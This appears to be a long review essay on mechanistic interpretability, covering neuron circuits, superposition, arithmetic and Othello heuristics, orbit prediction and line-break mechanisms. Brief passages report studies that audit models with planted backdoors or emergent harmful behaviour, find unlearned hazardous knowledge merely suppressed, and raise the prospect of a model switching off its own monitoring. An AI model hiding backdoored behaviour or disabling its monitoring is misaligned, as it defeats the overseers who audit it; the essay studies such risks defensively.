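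They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

- Detection: a second model used the description to judge whether a neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with these predictions undid 73% of the damage from switching it off, as a share of the most that could be undone.
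- Writing: a model used the description to compose text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of these. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even the vague description "American places" would pass the test for the Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah would be a better test. Simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible substitute undid 8 of those units, 73% would mean that the description undid about 5.8.

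Testing a description by writing new text helps guard against fitting it to old examples. If the text activates the neuron, the description is right about something that activates it, but may leave out other things that do. Together, the tests are substantial evidence that descriptions of strong activations can be found. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions became less precise, and the neurons less influential, as activations weakened. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

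### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers had already questioned whether sparse autoencoders were necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. Their main test used subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should give a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and the verb should also agree in longer sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

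They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, using 300 training examples, and kept the highest-ranked ones. They then replaced every other neuron's activation with its average and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. The score, which they call *faithfulness*, is

(preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the whole model − baseline),

where the baseline is the preference that remains when all the neurons have average values. Suppose the whole model prefers "are" by 5 points, the baseline is 1 point and the circuit alone gives 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 90%. They also did the reverse, replacing the neurons in the circuit and leaving the rest alone. In this case the preference should fall to the baseline, because otherwise some other part of the model can do the same job.

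About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The neuron circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features.

Earlier studies missed this partly because they measured the output of a transformer's *MLPs*, the blocks that contain its neurons. Each block computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them together to produce its output. The earlier studies treated the separate numbers in that output as "neurons", and circuits made of them had to be about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues think the neurons' own activations work better because the non-linear step acts on each one separately, which makes it useful for the network to align its features with them. Neurons matched the autoencoders only after the researchers also used a better way of estimating each neuron's effect.

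So researchers may have turned to a more complicated tool after comparing it with the wrong baseline. But the result doesn't show that neurons are the true units, because neurons and autoencoder features produced equally sparse circuits for the same behaviour, so sparsity is no reason to prefer either. Neurons have a practical advantage because they are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained.

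#### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can answer this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. After the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, an automated search found the 257 that contributed most to the answer. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study had found the same six groups in a different model, using features trained for the purpose.

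The descriptions came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), for which Choi, Huang and colleagues used a language model to describe every neuron in this model. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

The researchers picked the 23 neurons because their labels made sense, so selection alone could have produced a neat story. Their interventions are better evidence, because strengthening, weakening or reversing each group's activations changed the model's first choice of answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, didn't alter the first choice. Across all 50 questions of this kind, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron alone switched most answers from the capital to the state.

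These results support the claim that the model uses an intermediate step and that some neurons take part in it, but the roles of most of the 257 neurons remain unexplained. Connections are even harder to interpret. In the grammar task, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and needed roughly 100,000 connections between them to exceed 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

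### What a neuron adds

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published on 23 November 2026, took a different approach to mixed neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers. If the list is 2, 0, −1, an activation of 3 adds 6, 0, −3, and an activation of 1 adds 2, 0, −1. A neuron that responds to six unrelated phrases therefore adds a multiple of the same list for each of them.

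One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, and an automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention John. The neuron's output is still easy to read because it promotes the same word in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because that observation concerns what activates a neuron rather than what the neuron contributes. An investigator who used the John neuron to detect password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study, but the same neuron might be useful to someone who wanted the model to stop writing "John".

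They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it more plausible that the hidden structure can be found, because an investigator doesn't have to learn a new code for every layer.

Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could store many facts this way even if each neuron had one meaning, because combinations of neurons could distinguish far more facts than there are neurons. For example, there are more than 166 million ways to choose three neurons from 1,000.

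#### Uses that don't require a complete explanation

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activations steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

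The researchers also compared neurons in models before and after further training, including some models with planted backdoors and others that had developed broadly harmful behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and it suggested that further training reuses functions that neurons already had. This was a known-answer test, but the auditor had the original model for comparison, which many investigators do not.

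They then examined models from which hazardous cybersecurity knowledge had supposedly been removed. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Nanda had said much the same to Wiblin in 2025, when he suggested renaming the field of unlearning "knowledge suppression".

These uses need neurons that are informative about one behaviour, and would still work if most other neurons were unreadable. They therefore support the pragmatic camp in interpretability more than the hope of a complete explanation. Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better, which also fits Nanda's earlier verdict on simple probes.

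### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, extends the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The researchers allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many of its strongest neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold:

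| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are cleaner therefore depends on whether one counts the share of neurons active on each token or their absolute number. A smaller share means that more of the network is idle. The absolute number matters more to someone who wants to read an explanation, and nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons in total. Describing each one in just 20 words would take more than 26 million words, not including any description of the connections between them.

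The count doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, because they could all be readable no matter how many a model needs. Inneratom-ai's researchers say they are preparing a separate study of the 90% estimate.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token, and had not counted its neurons. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept from the published 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit. That is still sparse, but less so than the published figure suggests.

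The way a router sorts tokens among experts can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If the router sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in it will seem to respond to numbers. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

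### The texts that make a model look readable

The simplicity assumption always applies to some range of inputs, and the critic testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of texts is especially important here. The critic praises Goodfire's work and accepts that at least some of it probably carries over to other models. But researchers originally studied models' insides partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works on familiar text may add little to what one could learn by reading the prompt.

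The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment;
- random words strung together;
- rare tokens and phrases that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that companies give special emphasis in training;
- malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

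A neuron might represent "Colorado" in ordinary prose and do something else when the model has to learn an invented rule. In BERT, the same neuron had already seemed to represent different things in different datasets. The post offers no results on neurons in modern models, so this possibility is a reason to run more tests, not evidence that the descriptions fail. Researchers could test it fairly directly by freezing their existing descriptions, running the simulation test on each kind of text, and checking whether the 73% recovery holds.

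### Where superposition may remain

The case for superposition rests on more than the InceptionV1 circuits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points to toy networks that explicitly exhibited it, proving that it occurs in at least some situations. Superposition remains the standard account in recent surveys and textbooks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls polysemantic neurons a pervasive challenge in the most advanced models and presents the success of sparse autoencoders as a sign that researchers had been using the wrong coordinates.

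That success is weak evidence of superposition, because an autoencoder could also find readable features in a network without it. The toy networks are stronger evidence, but they show only that training can produce superposition under suitable conditions, not that it does so in a language model.

Defenders have a better reply to the recent experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that superposition suits rarely active features, while frequent ones may need their own directions. An audit of the strongest activations on ordinary text would mostly find frequent features. If a model stored a rare feature as a faint pattern over hundreds of neurons, setting weak activations to zero would erase it but barely affect the average loss. The 2.9% figure therefore limits how much ordinary prediction depends on such patterns, but it doesn't rule them out. Researchers could look for them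 by planting a rare feature in a model and checking whether it appears in a few neurons or in many.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model, but not in its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token, and about 459,000 neurons write to it, so the need for compression is much greater there than among the neurons.

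Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Goodfire's VPD method, which splits a model's weights into components, provides further evidence against heavy superposition. It found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if superposition were heavy. This evidence is weaker if the method misses some components.

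If Linsefors is right, both research programmes were partly correct. An investigator could read many individual neurons directly but would still need another tool, perhaps a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping signals that pass between them.

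## Networks that rely on many local rules

Someone could label every neuron in a model correctly and still have no short account of what the model does. The labels might describe thousands of *heuristics*, rules that each cover some inputs and push the output slightly towards the right answer. An investigator could understand each part of such a model, but the simplicity assumption would fail for the whole, because its shortest explanation would be a long list of rules.

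### Arithmetic by ranges and remainders

Schoolchildren learn a short algorithm for adding and subtracting, so arithmetic is a natural place to look for one in a language model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300. Llama3-8B receives each number as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method uses.

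The researchers identified the parts that mattered by replacing one part's activations with those from a different problem and measuring how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to get the answers right.

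Many of these neurons had recognisable patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, leaves a certain remainder when divided, or contains certain digits. Together, such neurons can produce an exact answer. In an invented example, one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

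An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. A neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most fit the pattern. This threshold is reasonable for addition, since only about half the problems that activated a randomly firing neuron would fit "the first number is even". It is weaker for division, where half of the allowed problems have the answer 0 and a broad pattern can cover nearly all of them.

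The interventions are better evidence. A general algorithm would use the same steps for every sum, so removing a step should affect all sums about equally. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. They also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons it depended on. Switching those off did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from other patterns.

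The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons together pushed less strongly towards the right answer. The researchers had expected mistakes where too few rules applied. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training history is public, the rules developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the pattern types by eye, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. Ranges and remainders that together identify a number could also be parts of one general method, as in the account of modular addition based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how newer models calculate. Models that read one digit at a time may also learn to calculate differently.

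### The patterns on an Othello board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that researchers trained on random games of Othello to predict legal moves. Nikankin and colleagues note that concurrent work in 2024 found that the network relies on many heuristics. Other evidence suggests a simpler structure, in which the network works out the board and then applies the rules. It sees only the list of moves, but a probe can read the state of every square from its activations. If researchers change the board that these activations represent, the predicted moves change to match the new board.

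A move in Othello is legal if a straight line of the opponent's pieces runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own pieces. The network has neurons for particular arrangements of pieces, whereas a programmer would write this rule once and apply it to all 64 squares. Of these arrangements, 1,036 matter for legal moves. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons identified groups of these arrangements almost perfectly. In the middle layers, switching off such a neuron lowered the probability of the move it supports by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%.

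The network also works out the board with rules that are only usually right. Under one rule, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When that inference is wrong, later layers correct it. The network's first choice is an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, whereas a simple exact program would never choose one.

A network that uses many local rules can still have a short description. Updating the board move by move takes up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. If an engineer unrolled the move-by-move loop and ran every check at once, an investigator would also find hundreds of detectors for particular squares, but a short scheme would generate them all. To tell a patchwork from a parallel algorithm, the investigator would have to find out whether the detectors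 follow such a scheme. The researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT thought a patchwork more likely but couldn't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside it.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed giving a trained model a small new task that depends on a system's hidden state, then looking at how the model generalises. This test doesn't require reading neurons. In Othello the hidden state is the board, so they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the model on a few examples. A model that organises games by their boards should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for different boards.

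On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for the first property and 0.624 for the second. An untrained transformer that learned only the new tasks scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on the game hadn't made the transformer rely more on the board. Four other types of network improved on the first measure but got worse on the second. When the researchers trained models to output the board itself, the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones. The networks seem to have kept the information needed to predict moves but not the rest. This is compatible with the successful probes, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use for a new task.

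Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems that were not in its training data.

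They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even though they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used an automatic search to find a formula that fitted its answers. The true force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked.

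A formula search always returns something, so the five formulas show that the model's answers followed no consistent law, not that it had learned five laws. The result is also weak evidence about how the model predicts orbits, because orbits can be predicted without using forces. Kepler did this with ellipses, which are also a compact rule.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. After training, the best linear readout of the bins' representations explained only 86% of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without more precise positions, a model can't accurately calculate distances or the forces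 that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors didn't build up. With a long record of past positions, these transformers fitted ellipses. When the researchers let them see only the most recent positions, they developed representations of Newtonian forces. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

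next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²,

where the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. The last two positions are therefore enough for a model that can calculate the force, while a model that wants to trace an ellipse benefits from a longer record.

So the same type of network can learn either compact rule, and the data format and the length of its memory help determine which one it learns. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they chose these restrictions. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know which restrictions lead to the right law.

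### How a model decides where to break a line

Emails, code and court rulings often keep every line below a fixed width, so a language model has to learn where the lines end. It receives tokens instead of letters, and nothing in the text states the width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their examples, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop. The model goes through four steps:

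1. It counts the characters in the current line. Several attention heads each make a rough estimate by multiplying a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different stretch of the line, and their sum gives roughly 42.
2. It measures the width. A similar set of heads counts the characters between earlier line breaks, which gives about 50.
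3. It compares the two. The model represents each count as a point on a curve. A *boundary head* rotates one curve so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and therefore responds when a line of any width is almost full. A single head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together show that about 8 remain.
4. It decides whether the word fits. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in directions at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Here 10 is more than 8, and the model breaks the line.

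The model stores the character count along a twisting curve in six dimensions, which was hard to find. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, which might suggest that the counts lie along a straight line. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range, whereas a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart in a small space. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried probes and interventions without knowing what to look for. They succeeded after a relative of the sparse autoencoder found ten features that respond to different parts of a line of text.

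Several tests support the mechanism. Erasing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the model's count of 42 with other counts changed whether it broke the line. The researchers also found that some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of changes to computer code. They predicted that these characters would disrupt the count in other kinds of text, and inserting them into the example did disrupt the line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. Of 180 pairs of characters they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly came from code.

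This account is compact because the same four steps cover line widths from 15 to 150 characters. But the first step is a collection of rough estimates, each suited to part of the line. A model's individual heads can therefore form a patchwork even though together they carry out a short algorithm. Parts of the mechanism remain unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width and how it handles words made of several tokens.

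Gurnee and colleagues deliberately chose a task that language models encounter often and perform well, and they suspect this is why the mechanism was so clear. Their result shows that a large model can contain a compact mechanism, but not how common such mechanisms are. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same approach to other models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. It also found features for the position in a line, but automatic descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting. A network can therefore contain a short algorithm that readable labels for its parts don't describe.

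A chess network provides another counterexample to the view that networks rely on many local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. A network that only matched patterns on the current board would not need them.

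### Simple functions from untidy weights

A network's behaviour can be simple even when its mechanism isn't. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks that take seven bits as input and output one. Since there are 128 possible inputs, any such function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and its complexity measured by how well that string compresses. Nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions are complex.

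The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. Individual simple functions turned up far more often than individual complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its complexity, but the number of functions with that complexity grows as 2^*K*. The two effects cancel, so an untrained network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one.

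To test whether this preference helps with learning, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. A total of 2^64 functions fit those 64 examples but differ on the other inputs, so picking one at random predicts the unseen outputs no better than tossing a coin. Networks whose weights started small predicted those outputs well if the true function was simple. Larger starting weights weakened the preference for simplicity, and networks that started with them did much worse on the same functions despite fitting all the training examples. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex functions.

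This is good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps small networks generalise. But Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the networks' outputs, not of their weights. Each network had ten layers of 40 neurons, with about 15,000 weights in total. A network with random weights can behave very simply, for example by always outputting 0, even though the weights themselves have no simple pattern. Simple functions are common in this experiment because so many of these patternless settings of the weights produce them.

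Training then adjusts the weights to produce the right outputs, with little pressure to simplify the mechanism. Weight decay or another added pressure can favour a simpler one, as it did for modular addition. The arithmetic study shows the same gap between function and mechanism, since Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons to approximate addition, a very simple function. Simplicity bias therefore supports the existence claim for a network's behaviour, but gives much less support for expecting a simple mechanism inside.

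### Whether an explanation can be short enough for people

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that investigators should stop expecting one. Their argument has five main premises:

1. In a complex system, huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and non-linearly. Scientists study such systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for instance, don't follow individual molecules.
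2. Large AI models are complex systems of this kind, and the complexity is part of what makes them powerful.
3. People can't fully explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next, so a complete step-by-step account of a similarly complex model is unlikely.
4. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to work with. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a vastly smaller model could probably have done the same job.
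5. Shortening an account means leaving out exceptions, and safety problems often arise in exceptional cases.

They also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those neurons did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should receive fewer resources. They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop.

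The fourth premise is a strong reason to doubt that one paragraph could explain everything a model does, since that would require compressing the weights about a billionfold. But investigators usually want to explain less. The four steps of line breaking fit in a paragraph because they describe only one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviours. Many behaviours may have no such simple explanation, but each successful explanation can still be useful by itself.

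Simon and colleagues agree that the main obstacle is complexity, not a lack of access. They compare a good theory to a map, which is useful because it leaves things out. Their theory would mostly predict overall statistics of training, so it fits the first premise fairly well. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* replies that biologists have come to understand complex systems at several levels of abstraction, and that researchers can experiment on a network much more freely than on a cell. Better access makes it easier to find whatever structure exists, but if a network has no short description, researchers will still need a long one.

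The fifth premise is harder to answer. Llama3-8B gets a sum wrong when the combined effect of many rules is a little too weak, so knowing that it uses ranges and remainders isn't enough to predict which sums it will get wrong. That would require adding up the contributions of thousands of neurons. However, the same objection applies to representation engineering, because a pattern of activity that represents honesty in most examples is also a summary, and it may be wrong in the unusual cases that matter most.

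How serious this is depends on the purpose. Knowing that "@@" disrupts the counting heads helps a lot if the goal is correct line breaks in documents that contain code, but guaranteeing that a model will never deceive its users requires knowing about every exception.

Another reply is that a person doesn't have to hold the whole explanation in mind. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest because it sells interpretability research, already uses AI agents to do much of the sorting and describing of a model's parts. In July 2025, Anthropic published a note on agents that audit models, partly with interpretability tools. An agent could keep a list of a million rules and work out which ones apply to a given input, so the list would have to be accurate and searchable but wouldn't have to be short.

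People would then have to decide whether to trust the agent's list. They could test its predictions on new inputs without reading the rules, but they would probably miss an error in a rarely used rule. The list also has to be useful in ways the model's weights aren't, since running the model already gives its exact output for any input. The agent's million rules would be worth having if people could use them to answer questions that running the model can't settle in a reasonable time, such as whether any input would make the model switch off its own monitoring.
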